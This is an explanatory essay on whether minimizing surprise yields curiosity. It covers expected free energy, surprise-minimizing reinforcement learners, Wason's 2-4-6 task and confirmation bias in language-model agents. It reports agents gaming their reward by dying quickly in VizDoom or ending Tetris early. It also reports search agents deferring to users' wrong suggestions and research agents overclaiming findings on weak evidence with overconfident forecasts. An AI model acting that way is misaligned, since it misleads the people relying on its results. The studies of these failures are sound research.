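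With the 99% preference, the first term of $G$ is 0.01 bits for a lit lamp and 6.64 for a dark one. The deciding switch leaves the lamp dark half the time, so its first term averages 3.33, and the one bit of information lowers $G$ only to 2.33. The agent therefore presses the known switch. Planning further ahead does not change this, because no switch lights the lamp more reliably than the known one, so learning the rule would never help the agent light the lamp later. The two switches tie when the preference for light is 80%. Learning the rule can never lower $G$ by more than one bit, but the first term for a dark lamp grows without limit as the preference approaches 100%.

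Epistemic value therefore gets an agent out of the dark room only if its preferences are weak enough or the information is plentiful enough. Sajid and colleagues consider it an advantage that active inference needs no separate setting to weigh exploration against reward, although they say the precision of the agent's priors plays a similar role. On the device, the strength of the preference sets this balance, and someone still has to choose that strength or let the agent learn it.

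Even the agent with flat preferences investigates only once. After it presses the deciding switch, it knows the rule. Every switch then has a $G$ of 1, so the agent has no reason to choose one over another. Similarly, a room it had nothing left to learn about would be as good to it as any other.

$G$ can also be written as risk plus ambiguity, as Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) do in a footnote in *Sophisticated Inference*. Risk is the KL divergence between the predicted and the preferred results, and ambiguity is the uncertainty that would remain about the result if the agent knew the cause. With flat preferences, the known switch has 1 bit of risk and no ambiguity, the coin switch has 1 bit of ambiguity and no risk, and the deciding switch has neither. The known switch has risk because its lamp is always lit, while the agent prefers to see light and dark equally often. So an agent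 with flat preferences prefers variety, as well as having no interest in any one result.

*Sophisticated Inference* illustrates epistemic value with a gambling game. One of two outer arms increases the player's winnings and the other reduces them, but the player doesn't know which is which and can't switch after choosing. A central arm pays nothing but reveals the better one. An agent that minimizes expected free energy pulls the central arm first. An ordinary reward-maximizer would do the same if it planned its next move for each possible answer, since the answer is worth money. The deciding switch tests curiosity more strictly, because an agent with flat preferences gains only knowledge from learning the rule.

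Some claims that expected free energy solves the problem rely on its preference term rather than its information-gain term. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) states that adding expected free energy "elegantly solves" the problem, but gives Friston's earlier explanation, that humans do not expect to spend long periods in the dark.

### Does curiosity follow from minimizing surprise?

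Adding a reward for information can make an agent curious, but the free-energy principle would explain more if curiosity followed from minimizing surprise. Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue in *Curious Inferences* (2020), a second reply to Sun and Firestone, that it does. They argue that to keep its prediction error low over a long period, a creature must reduce its uncertainty about the world, even if this increases error at first. In their account, the epistemic terms "arise naturally" from the mathematics once the creature plans over sequences of actions.

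The ten-round calculation for the device counts against this argument, because even with a long horizon, the agent explored only when it had no sufficiently predictable option. The argument is stronger for animals, whose surroundings rarely stay predictable. Food runs out and predators arrive, so what an animal learns now can prevent surprises later. But the animal would still explore only as far as exploring lowers its later surprise.

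Sun and Firestone make a similar point about people, who replay favourite songs from which they have nothing left to learn. They add that a terminally ill patient may take an exciting trip with no future in which to use what they learn. Sun and Firestone also object that Seth and colleagues never state the period over which a creature minimizes its surprise, which could be a day or a lifetime. Seth and colleagues had already conceded that their approach might not explain roller coasters and poetry in detail. They treat the free-energy principle as a framework for producing testable hypotheses, not as a testable hypothesis itself. That is a reasonable defence of a research programme, but it means dropping the claim that the principle already explains why people leave dark rooms.

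Three of the four people who signed that letter had also written *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which reaches a less favourable result. Millidge and colleagues extended the variational free energy to future observations while keeping its form, and called the result the free energy of the future. It differs from expected free energy in one place:

$$\text{FEF} = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 p(\theta \mid y, d) - \log_2 \tilde p(y, \theta)], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[\log_2 p(\theta) - \log_2 \tilde p(y, \theta)].$$

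The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the results and causes that the agent forecasts, and $\tilde p(y, \theta)$ combines its preference over results with its posterior belief about causes. The first formula starts from the posterior and the second from the prior. The two differ by exactly the expected information gain, so $G$ is the free energy of the future minus that gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the epistemic term is "present by construction" and does not follow from minimizing free energy into the future.

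They go further and argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. They split it into two terms, one for how well the hidden causes account for the preferred results and one for how far beliefs move. The second term is added, so an agent minimizing the total has a reason to learn as little as possible. With flat preferences on the device, the two effects cancel for the deciding switch, and its free energy of the future is 1, the same as for the known switch. The agent therefore has no reason to investigate.

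Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which is the KL divergence between the future the agent forecasts and the one it desires. It also contains the epistemic term, which here follows from a principle that is easy to state. But it also subtracts the ambiguity, so experiments score better when their results are uncertain for any reason. With flat preferences, the coin switch and the deciding switch both get a value of 0, so the agent again can't tell a random lamp from an informative one.

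Millidge's thesis, *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021), summarizes the letter as saying that the exploratory drives of expected free energy, and of other objectives such as the replacement, are enough to get an agent out of dark rooms. The device supports this for agents with weak preferences. This is a more modest claim than saying that an organism must be curious because it minimizes surprise.

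Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) instead starts from the physics of systems that settle into a steady state and derives expected free energy as an upper bound on the surprise of a future state. An agent that lowers the bound would keep its surprise low. Millidge and colleagues find that expected free energy is usually a lower bound on expected surprise, because it subtracts an information gain that is never negative. Reducing it further can therefore leave the surprise unchanged. They allow for an exception when the agent's approximate beliefs are poor, and they note that the original theory concerned continuous time, where their conclusions may not hold.

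A later analysis, *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024), compares the formulas in use and finds no single foundation for all of them. All of them can be derived in one setting, but nobody has proposed a justification for expected free energy there. That setting also requires the agent's preferences to be compatible with how its model links causes to observations. For example, the partial switch lights the lamp only 90% of the time even under rule A, so no preference between the rules could produce a 99% preference for a lit lamp. In the other setting, a justification exists but covers only two of the formulas.

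A designer can still use the epistemic term by rewarding information gain directly, without deriving it from surprise. Millidge and colleagues say their result does not cast doubt on the usefulness of information gain for exploration.

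## What agents trained to minimize surprise do

Some agents rewarded only for avoiding surprise have learned to play Tetris or to keep their balance while boxes flew at them. Others stood still, which is what all such agents would do according to the dark-room argument. The main difference was whether an agent's surroundings kept changing when it did nothing.

### How SMiRL works

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, trained agents in video games and simulated robots without rewarding them for winning or staying upright. SMiRL is short for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to increase its total reward. A state is everything the agent observes at one moment, such as the whole Tetris board. Training repeats these steps:

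1. At the start of an episode, the program clears its record of past states.
2. The policy picks an action.
3. The environment moves to a new state $s$, and the agent receives $\log p_\theta(s)$. Here $p_\theta$ is a probability distribution over states, and its parameters $\theta$ come from the states seen so far in the episode.
4. The program adds $s$ to the record and fits $\theta$ again.
5. After a batch of episodes, the learning algorithm updates the policy.

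The reward is the log score of a fixed prediction that the next state will resemble earlier ones. In Tetris, $\theta$ holds the share of past boards on which each of the 40 cells was full. If a cell was empty on nine boards out of ten, it lowers the reward by 0.15 bits when it is empty again and by 3.3 bits when it is full. An agent therefore earns the most by keeping the board nearly empty.

The policy also receives $\theta$ and the number of steps so far, because otherwise the same board could bring different rewards for reasons the policy couldn't observe. These inputs also let the agent plan to change what counts as familiar. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot in changeable weather that builds a shelter. Building is unfamiliar, but the inside of the shelter soon becomes very predictable.

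### Tetris, Doom and a robot on a cliff

After 3,000 rounds of training, the Tetris agent played almost perfectly and never lost a game, doing as well as an agent rewarded for not losing. The researchers also trained agents with two novelty-seeking methods, the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM) and random network distillation (RND), which reward unfamiliar states. Those agents built ever more varied piles of blocks, and their scores fell.

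In VizDoom, a research version of the shooting game Doom, SMiRL agents learned to dodge fireballs, while the novelty-seekers took more damage as training went on. A simulated humanoid that started out sliding towards a cliff at one metre per second learned to brace itself at the edge. Another humanoid learned to stay on a pedestal while random forces pushed it and boxes hit it. The novelty-seekers jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal, because they could find novelty in the many different ways to fall.

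SMiRL was less successful where the agent had to explore first. On a treadmill, the agent learned to jump forward, but it developed a good walking gait only with an added novelty reward. In a haunted house, enemies chased the agent until it found a safe room behind doors that moved between episodes. The best policy was to search for the doors, accepting more surprise early for much less later. This fits Seth and colleagues' argument that minimizing surprise over a long period calls for curiosity. But with SMiRL alone, the agent did not explore enough to reach the safe room, and it learned this policy only with an added bonus for visiting new places.

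The agents also found it easier to stay predictable by losing quickly. In VizDoom, they got themselves killed as quickly as possible because each new life began in a similar state, so the researchers had to make the player invulnerable. In Tetris, agents ended the game early by stacking pieces in a single tower. They learned to clear rows only after the researchers made the episode continue after a loss, with a new board but the same record of past states.

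### Unstable and static environments

Berseth and colleagues call an environment unstable if disruptive events keep producing new states even when the agent does nothing purposeful. Tetris is unstable because pieces keep falling. In a static environment, little happens unless the agent takes a coordinated series of actions. They warn that a SMiRL agent may find a trivial way to keep entropy low there.

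Researchers tested whether an environment was stable by comparing the entropy of the states visited by three agents: one trained with SMiRL, one trained with RND and one acting at random. In a stable environment, random actions change little, so SMiRL can't lower entropy much below the random agent's, but RND can raise it far above. In an unstable environment, the random agent's entropy is already high, so RND adds little and SMiRL can remove a lot. The relative entropy gap is calculated by subtracting the random agent's entropy from that of each trained agent and adding the two results. A negative gap indicates an unstable environment.

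| Game | SMiRL minus random | RND minus random | Relative entropy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doom, DefendTheLine | −43.1 | −0.3 | −43.4 |
| Tetris | −11.9 | 1.5 | −10.4 |
| Doom, TakeCover | −7.3 | −1.2 | −8.5 |
| Assault | −56.9 | 11.3 | −45.6 |
| Gravitar | −26.5 | 30.8 | 4.3 |
| Berzerk | −2.9 | 17.2 | 14.3 |

The last three are Atari games. Most of the Atari games lacked a clear negative gap, and the researchers expected SMiRL to do poorly on them. The test requires training both agents first, so designers can't use it to decide in advance whether SMiRL is worth trying. It also measures how far an agent can lower entropy, not how much skill this takes. In Assault, which has the most negative gap, the agent was good at shooting ships but hid on the left of the screen.

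The device with four switches is a static environment. Suppose the state is just the lamp, and the record starts with one lit lamp and one dark one. An agent that presses the known switch ten times then earns $\log_2(\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 \cdots \tfrac{10}{11}) = -3.46$ bits. It earns the same from ten presses of the deciding switch, because that switch's lamp is either always lit or always dark. It averages −8.5 bits with the partial switch and −10.8 with the coin switch. An agent that left the device alone for ten rounds, with the lamp dark, would also earn −3.46 bits. Once an agent has a run of identical states, trying another switch can only lower its reward.

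### Switching between more and less surprise

A designer who doesn't know whether an environment is static could let the program find out. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, had a bandit algorithm decide before each episode whether to reward the agent for low surprise or for high surprise. A bandit algorithm picks repeatedly from a few options, favouring the one that has paid best while still trying the others. Here the payment was

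$$f = \left| \frac{H - H_{\text{random}}}{H_{\text{random}}} \right|,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the agent's states over the episode and $H_{\text{random}}$ that of an agent acting at random. A random agent doesn't respond to what it observes, so the researchers took a large difference in either direction as a sign of control.

Two games separate the effects of the rewards. One is a static maze with a goal, and in the other the player catches butterflies that move at random. Agents trained only to minimize surprise stood still in the maze but caught butterflies, since fewer butterflies meant less variety. Agents trained only to maximize surprise reached the goal but left the butterflies alone. The adaptive agent reached the goal, caught more than half of the butterflies on a large map, and consistently survived all 200 steps in Tetris.

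On a small map, the adaptive agent learned to avoid butterflies, although even the random agent caught most of them. The random agent's entropy was already fairly low, so the bandit had little incentive to choose surprise minimization. On the large map, the agent avoided butterflies at high densities, caught nearly all of them at very low densities, and alternated between the two behaviours at intermediate densities. The reward therefore measures how much the agent changes the entropy of its surroundings, which may have little to do with whether its behaviour is useful.

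The results on existing games were also mixed. In the Atari game Freeway, the surprise-minimizer scored zero, while the adaptive agent did slightly better than the surprise-maximizer. The adaptive agent also did well in simplified versions of Freeway and Breakout. In simplified Space Invaders and Seaquest, agents trained on the game's own score had about the same entropy as random agents, so controlling entropy didn't help agents play well.

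On the device, the adaptive agent's bandit would choose to minimize surprise, because that changes the entropy more than maximizing surprise does. An agent pressing switches at random sees an entropy of 0.61 bits under rule A and 1 bit under rule B. Pressing only the known switch reduces the entropy to zero, a 100% change under either rule. Maximizing surprise can raise it to at most 1 bit, a 64% change under rule A and no change under rule B. The adaptive agent would therefore also keep the lamp constant.

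### Agents that repeat one action

Active inference adds an epistemic term to stop agents from settling for what they can already predict. In Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing deep active inference*, one version of this term had the opposite effect. The researchers built agents from neural networks and gave them the task of dragging a shape to the correct corner of an image. For each action $a$, the agent estimated

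$$G(a) = D(p(s' \mid s, a) \,\|\, q(s')) - \psi r$$

and aimed for the lowest value. Here $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is its forecast of the next hidden state, $q(s')$ is what it infers once it has seen the next image, $r$ is the task reward and $\psi$ the weight of that reward. The KL divergence is large when the image contradicts the forecast. Since the agent minimizes $G$, it has a reason to choose actions whose results it forecasts well.

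Unlike the formula for expected free energy in the previous section, which subtracts the information gain, this one adds a divergence. The derivation starts with a term that equals minus the information gain when the posterior is exact. It then replaces the posterior, which differs for each possible image, with a single distribution. This turns the term into a KL divergence, which is never negative, so the formula now penalizes the agent for changing its beliefs.

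The agent almost always moved the shape down. Its forecasts were confident for that action and very uncertain for the other three, apparently because it had collected so little data on them. The trained agent thus showed the easy-experiment problem, because it became very good at predicting the result of one repeated action and learned little about the others. Moving down also earned zero task reward on average, while the other actions earned less. Only agents that maximized nothing but the task reward solved the task. The best of them, a standard reinforcement learner, collected about 50,000 points in total, compared with about −7,000 for agents that acted at random.

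Champion and colleagues tried three other versions of the epistemic term, and none solved the task. Two also favoured actions with confident or accurate forecasts. The third rewarded a drop in uncertainty about the hidden state, which is closer to information gain, but that agent broke down numerically during training. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the term has the wrong sign, but not whether a term with the correct sign would have worked. Agents that acted at random learned to predict sequences of images better than the agent that solved the task, because they had tried all the actions.

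Pazem, Krumm and colleagues (2024) found and corrected the same problem in the equations of *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)*. Their agent strengthens the parts of its world model that lead to correct predictions, but a separate rule picks its actions. If the agent prefers whatever is already probable under its model, its expected free energy for an action equals the information the action would bring. Minimizing this quantity would keep the agent in the most predictable region, which they identify as the dark-room problem. They reversed the sign so that the agent sought information while it learned the model, and gave it a task afterwards.

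They tested this in a grid of nine squares where several squares smell the same. Agents that sought information first ended up with better models than agents trained on the task from the start. When both moved at random, the middle half of the information-seekers could predict 36 to 40 steps without a mistake, compared with 25 to 39 for the others. But the information-seekers needed 28,000 episodes to reach a standard that the others reached in 17,500.

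### One reward for both kinds of environment

A reward for information could in principle replace the switching that Hugessen and colleagues used. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) propose rewarding an action for the information it gives about how the environment works, minus a penalty for randomness that learning can't remove. With their penalty weight of 0.5, the deciding switch on the device scores 1, the known switch 0, the partial switch −0.22 and the coin switch −0.5, so the agent investigates the deciding switch first. Once it knows the rule, that switch and the known switch both score 0 and the other two score less, so the agent settles on predictable results.

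They tested a program called PRIME on small versions of the maze and butterfly games, training each agent 15 times. The last column gives the highest share of episodes in which the agent found the exit, averaged over 20 episodes in a row.

| Agent | Butterflies caught per episode | Best rate of finding the exit |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.29 | 0% |
| SMiRL | 2.71 | 1% |
| RND | 3.26 | 100% |
| PRIME | 3.47 | 79% |
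| Trained on the task | 4.11 | 93% |

SMiRL failed in the maze and did only slightly better than random with the butterflies. But RND, an older method, did well in both games, so these results don't show that a new reward was necessary. They also don't test information gain very directly, because PRIME's measure of disagreement between its networks was close to zero, and in practice its reward for novelty depended on how often it had tried an action in a situation. Furutanpey and Dustdar did not compare PRIME with the adaptive agent.

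By the end of training, PRIME was finding the exit in only 4% of episodes. The researchers expected this, because PRIME had nothing left to learn from the maze. The other agents without a task reward also stopped going to the exit.

### Predictability as a reward in the laboratory

Agents rewarded for predictability learned skilled behaviour when the environment kept disrupting itself, they could counteract the disruption, and they had no easier way to avoid it. In Tetris, they had an easier way until the researchers changed the rules. The behaviour also depends on what the agent observes. An agent that could cover its own camera would have little reason to learn to dodge fireballs.

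Most laboratory experiments are more like the maze. A metal bar stays at room temperature and a program doesn't run until somebody starts the experiment. An agent rewarded for predictable observations could get the highest reward by leaving the equipment alone. Some things in a laboratory change by themselves, such as the temperature of an oven or the condition of a sample, and the same reward could teach an agent to keep them steady. Berseth and colleagues found that adding this reward to a task reward sped up learning in games where the agent had to avoid accidents. But an agent that had learned to hold an oven at 200 degrees would have no reason to find out what happens at 300.

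## Confirmation-seeking in people and language models

People often test their ideas on cases that they expect to come out right, even when nobody pays them to. A farmer who believes that a new fertilizer works might try it only on his best field, or blame a poor harvest on the weather. Both are forms of confirmation bias. A bonus for every harvest he predicts correctly would also give him an incentive to choose easy tests. A designer can remove such an incentive by changing the reward, but the agent may still choose easy tests or read the results favourably.

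### Wason's 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it. They could propose other sets of three numbers, and the experimenter said whether each set fitted the rule. They also wrote down their reason for each proposal, which showed what rule they had in mind. They could announce a rule at any time and continue if it was wrong. Sessions lasted up to 45 minutes.

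The rule was "any three numbers in increasing order". Someone who first guesses "even numbers going up by two" may try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. The answer is yes each time, so the guess seems increasingly well supported even though it is wrong.

In Wason's experiment, six people announced the correct rule at the first attempt, and 21 found it eventually. Wason compared how many of the participants' proposals contradicted their current guess with how many fitted it. People who were right first time made 1.79 incompatible proposals for every compatible one, while those who were wrong made only 0.24. Among those who were wrong at first, the ratio was 0.50 for people who got the rule on their second announcement and 0.19 for those who didn't. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which later gave language models a version of the task, restates these ratios.

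People chose compatible tests even though nothing in the task rewarded a "yes". The figures do not prove that these tests caused the failures, though. Only six people were right first time, and they may have been better at thinking of other rules. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* also notes that people can solve the problem without trying to disconfirm anything. For instance, someone who happens to think of "increasing numbers" can test that guess with 1, 5, 40, which fits it but contradicts "even numbers going up by two".

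### When a positive test can refute a guess

A positive test checks a case that should have the property if the tester's current hypothesis is right. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of what psychologists called confirmation bias is a general preference for positive tests. Whether a positive test can refute a hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis relates to the true rule. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, set out all the possible relations. The table illustrates three of them, using hypotheses that fit the sequence 2, 4, 6.

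| Guess | True rule | A positive test | A negative test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers going up by two | Any increasing numbers | 8, 10, 12: yes, guess survives | 1, 2, 3: yes, guess refuted |
| Any increasing numbers | Even numbers going up by two | 1, 2, 3: no, guess refuted | 6, 4, 2: no, guess survives |
| Three even numbers | Any increasing numbers | 6, 4, 2: no, guess refuted | 1, 2, 3: yes, guess refuted |

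In the first row, the guess is narrower than the rule. Every triple that fits the guess also fits the rule, so a positive test always gets a yes and can never refute the guess. In the second row, the guess is broader than the rule, and only a positive test can refute it. In the third row, the two overlap, and either kind of test can refute the guess. Wason chose a very broad rule, so most people's guesses were too narrow for positive tests to refute. Positive testing would have worked well in a task with a narrow rule.

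Paying for predictions would have a different effect from a preference for positive tests. Suppose someone gives a 70% probability to "even numbers going up by two" and 30% to "any increasing numbers". They are certain that 8, 10, 12, a positive test, will get a yes and that 6, 4, 2, a negative test, will get a no. Under the log score, both tests have an expected payment of 0. The useful test is 1, 2, 3, which has an expected payment of −0.881 bits, the same as the partial switch on the device. Swapping the two probabilities makes 1, 2, 3 a positive test of the favoured guess but leaves its expected payment unchanged. A person paid for predictions would avoid it in both cases. Telling them to run more negative tests would not help, because they could choose 6, 4, 2.

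### What a confirmed prediction is worth

The philosopher Deborah Mayo developed an idea like Popper's demand for risky predictions into a theory of severe tests. On her account, passing a test supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis would probably have failed had it been false.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. For a hypothesis $H$, an experiment $d$ and a result $y$, it is

$$\frac{P(y \mid H, d)}{P(y \mid \text{not } H, d)}.$$

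To update their beliefs, an observer multiplies the odds of the hypothesis before the experiment by this ratio. A ratio above 1 supports the hypothesis, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 changes nothing. For the device with four switches, the ratios for rule A against rule B are:

| Switch | Ratio if the lamp lights | Ratio if it stays dark |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 | cannot happen |
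| Coin | 1 | 1 |
| Deciding | infinite | 0 |
| Partial | 1.8 | 0.2 |

For the known switch, the ratio is 100% divided by 100%, and it stays at 1 however many correct predictions the agent adds. A prediction that could fail may still provide no evidence. The prediction that the coin switch will light the lamp fails half the time whether rule A is true or false, so its success is no evidence for rule A either.

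The likelihood ratio also depends on the rival hypothesis. A yes to 8, 10, 12 is equally likely under "even numbers going up by two" and "any increasing numbers", so the ratio is 1. But a yes rules out "the second number is twice the first", which also fits 2, 4, 6. Wason's participants were therefore learning something from their positive tests, though they could not learn from them that their guess was too narrow.

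### Language models in the 2-4-6 task

Jhaveri and colleagues tested language models on 80 games with 16 rules. Each game began with three numbers that fitted four of the rules, one of which was the target. For example, −77, 75, −47 are all odd, have mixed signs, have their largest number in the middle and include a multiple of 3. In each of 45 turns, the model gave its current guess, proposed three numbers and was told whether they fitted the target. It was never told whether its guess was right, and it succeeded if it gave the correct rule at any point. To count compatible and incompatible tests, the researchers used another model to turn each guess into a short program, then ran the program on the proposed numbers. One researcher checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

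The paper counts eleven models, but three of them are the same models with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out its thinking before answering. The test ratio in the table is the number of incompatible tests for every compatible one, under the basic instructions. The last two columns show how two changes to the instructions affected success.

| Model | Success | Test ratio | Success with Think-in-Opposites | Success with Dual-Goal |
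|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without reasoning* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 0.35 | 6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 0.72 | 29% | 13% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 0.50 | 36% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 0.37 | 38% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 0.25 | 16% | 14% |
| *With reasoning* | | | | |
| Qwen3-8B | 21% | 0.15 | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-14B | 34% | 0.19 | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41% | 0.14 | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 35% | 0.32 | 46% | 50% |
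| QwQ-32B | 50% | 0.36 | 59% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 0.66 | 78% | 78% |

Every model ran more compatible than incompatible tests, although it earned nothing for a yes during the game. Its earlier training may still have encouraged the habit. Among both reasoning and non-reasoning models, those with a higher ratio of incompatible to compatible tests tended to succeed more often. But the three Qwen3 models found more rules with reasoning switched on, even though they ran a larger share of compatible tests, so the ratio can't fully explain success.

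Psychologists first devised both changes to the instructions for use with people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick a feature of the previous example and test numbers that are opposite in that respect. Dual-Goal asks for two rules, one for triples called DAX and one for all other triples, called MED, and the model receives "DAX" or "MED" as feedback instead of yes or no. Jhaveri and colleagues report that the interventions raised average success from 42% to 56%. Those figures match the six runs with reasoning, but across all eleven runs the average rose from about 32% to 39%, and three of the five models without reasoning did worse with Dual-Goal.

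The results by type of rule fit Klayman and Ha's argument. In the runs with reasoning, Dual-Goal raised average success from about 14% to 72% on rules about signs, such as "all positive", but lowered it from about 65% to 57% on rules about properties of numbers. Three of the five rules about properties are very narrow, such as "all cube numbers", so a model's guess is more likely to be too broad and a positive test is more likely to refute it. The results by rule type do not add up exactly to the overall success rates, but the discrepancy is much smaller than the difference between the two types of rule.

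The researchers also gave the Qwen3 models a list of possible rules and told them that each was equally likely. Think-in-Opposites then roughly doubled the test ratio of the 14B and 32B models, to about 2, but their success rates hardly changed. One stayed at 79% and the other rose from 77% to 79%. The 8B model's success rate rose from 69% to 78%. Each game allowed only four tests, which left less room to improve, but the result suggests that some of the benefit in the main experiment came from thinking of more rules, not only from testing them differently.

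Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to make the change permanent. They collected 72,000 test turns generated with the Think-in-Opposites instructions and trained models to produce the same responses without the instructions. Qwen3-32B, trained on its own responses, improved from 41% to 64% on rules it had not seen in training, and its test ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.33. Qwen3-8B went from 21% to 35% when trained on its own responses, a change just short of statistical significance, and reached 59% when trained on the 32B model's responses.

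The larger model's improvement carried over to a different task, the Blicket test, which psychologists designed for children. A player puts objects on a machine to find out which ones switch it on and by what rule. The trained Qwen3-32B solved 77% of these games, up from 57% before training. But the untrained model solved 86% when told to think in opposites. None of the trained 8B models improved significantly.

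The researchers then told the models when they got a mathematics problem wrong and let them retry up to five times. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American school competition, the trained 8B model eventually solved 60%, compared with 33% for the original. The 32B model's gain, from 73% to 80%, was not statistically significant. This experiment measures how well a model revises an answer it has been told is wrong, which is a different skill from choosing a test that might show the answer is wrong.

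### Newer models

The models in *Failing to Falsify* date from 2024 and 2025. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested twelve models, including the more recent GPT-5.2-Chat, on a word version of the task. The player sees three items, such as three vertebrates, and must work out the hidden category, perhaps "animal". It proposes three more items at a time, for up to 20 turns. Since the first items come from a narrower category within the hidden one, the player's first guess is usually too narrow, and it needs negative tests.

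GPT-5.2-Chat found the category in 75% of 100 games, and 27% of its tests were positive. Models without a reasoning mode succeeded in 33% to 41% of games, and 66% to 82% of their tests were positive. Across all twelve models, those that used a larger share of positive tests tended to succeed less often (rank correlation −0.78). The researchers built the games to need negative tests, so this correlation does not show that negative tests are better in general. But they also checked how each guess related to the true category, which Jhaveri and colleagues had not done. For all but one model, the guess was too narrow in more than half of the turns.

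Failure also had other causes. In 92% of the games it lost, GPT-5.2-Chat had guessed at least one rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter or number of vowels. A player that never thinks of the right kind of rule can keep refuting its guesses without finding the correct rule.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, examined how still newer models choose evidence separately from how they interpret it. Agents answered questions by searching small collections of invented documents. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer, said they believed it but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. This reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 42 percentage points but had no detectable effect on three of Anthropic's models, including Claude Opus 5.

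When the user suggested a wrong answer, GPT-5.6 Sol mainly failed to find the evidence against it. Its searches were 41 percentage points less likely to turn up a document that contradicted the suggestion, but in the 66 cases where it opened such a document, it never gave the wrong answer. MiniMax M2.5, an open model, mainly failed to use the evidence. The suggestion barely changed how often it found contradicting documents, but after opening one it still appeared to adopt the wrong answer in 45% of cases. These results may not reflect a preference for confirmation, since an agent might instead be deferring to the user. The search tool also matched keywords, so an agent that searched for the suggested name would mostly find documents about that name.

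The two problems can also need different remedies. When Xiao and Yu told agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis, MiniMax M2.5 opened contradicting documents 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. GLM-5, another open model, became 30 points more accurate while opening hardly any more of these documents.

Agents also seek confirmation when it brings no obvious advantage. In *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026), agents diagnosed a simulated appliance, and the game told them separately whether their diagnosis was right. They still chose actions likely to confirm their current diagnosis in about half of all turns, though less often when they began with more uncertainty. The researchers saw no reason for a rational agent to prefer these actions to the most informative one. Other researchers have built agents that choose the most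 informative action. But Klayman and Ha's argument implies that a confirmatory action can sometimes be the most informative, so the share of turns spent on confirmatory actions doesn't by itself show how many turns the agents wasted.

### Agents that set their own standard of evidence

An agent can also run reasonable tests and then accept too little evidence. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave four agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight variables that might predict them. The agents could try different forecasting models within a budget of 40 steps, and then had to say whether their forecasts would beat the historical average. They could conclude that nothing would, and they decided for themselves how much evidence to require.

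In 110 of the samples, none of the variables predicted returns, and in 80 others, one of them explained 1% of the variation. Liu compared the agents with a conventional regression test that corrected for the number of variables it examined. A false positive is a claim to beat the average when no variable predicted returns, and a detection is the same claim when one did. The likelihood ratio of the claim is the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate.

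| | False positives | Detections | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% | 2.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% | 3.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% | 1.2 |
| Regression test | 8% | 56% | 7 |

GPT-6.1 Terra detected the most predictors, but its claim to have found one less than doubles the odds that a predictor of this strength exists. A claim from Qwen3-32B is almost worthless as evidence. Liu then loosened the regression test until it gave as many false positives as each agent. The three commercial agents were neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the loosened test, so their weaker likelihood ratios seem to come mainly from accepting weaker evidence. Qwen3-32B was clearly worse than the loosened test.

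Liu next added a sentence instructing the commercial agents to claim success only if they would reject the null hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% significance level, after accounting for every model they had tried. False positives fell to 3% for Claude Opus 5.5, 1% for GPT-6.1 Terra and zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, but detections of real predictors also fell, to 45%, 15% and 6%. A claim of success from Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.1 Terra now had a likelihood ratio of about 16, although this estimate rests on only three false positives for Claude Opus 5.5 and one for GPT-6.1 Terra.

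The agents' expectations also affected their conclusions. In a separate set of simulated samples, Claude Opus 5.5 claimed success in 61% of cases when told that earlier research pointed to a real signal, and in 32% when told that success was very unlikely. The gap was even larger for the other two commercial agents. Some difference is reasonable, because someone with good grounds to expect a signal needs less new evidence to believe in one. But the agents were also too confident without such hints. In the main experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 gave its successful-looking forecasts an average 59% chance of beating the historical average over the next 360 months, and 41% of them did. The figures for GPT-6.1 Terra were 66% and 35%.

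Liu suggests that researchers could let the agent build the forecast but apply a fixed test to data it has not seen. When Liu tried this on the same samples, the test gave no more than 5% false positives but detected only 25% to 28% of the real predictors.

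## Expected information gain as a rule for choosing experiments

Liu's fixed test stops an agent from claiming too much on weak evidence, but the agent still needs a way to decide which evidence to collect. One rule is to run the experiment with the highest expected information gain, known in active inference as epistemic value. This rule gives the agent no credit for an experiment whose result it already knows.

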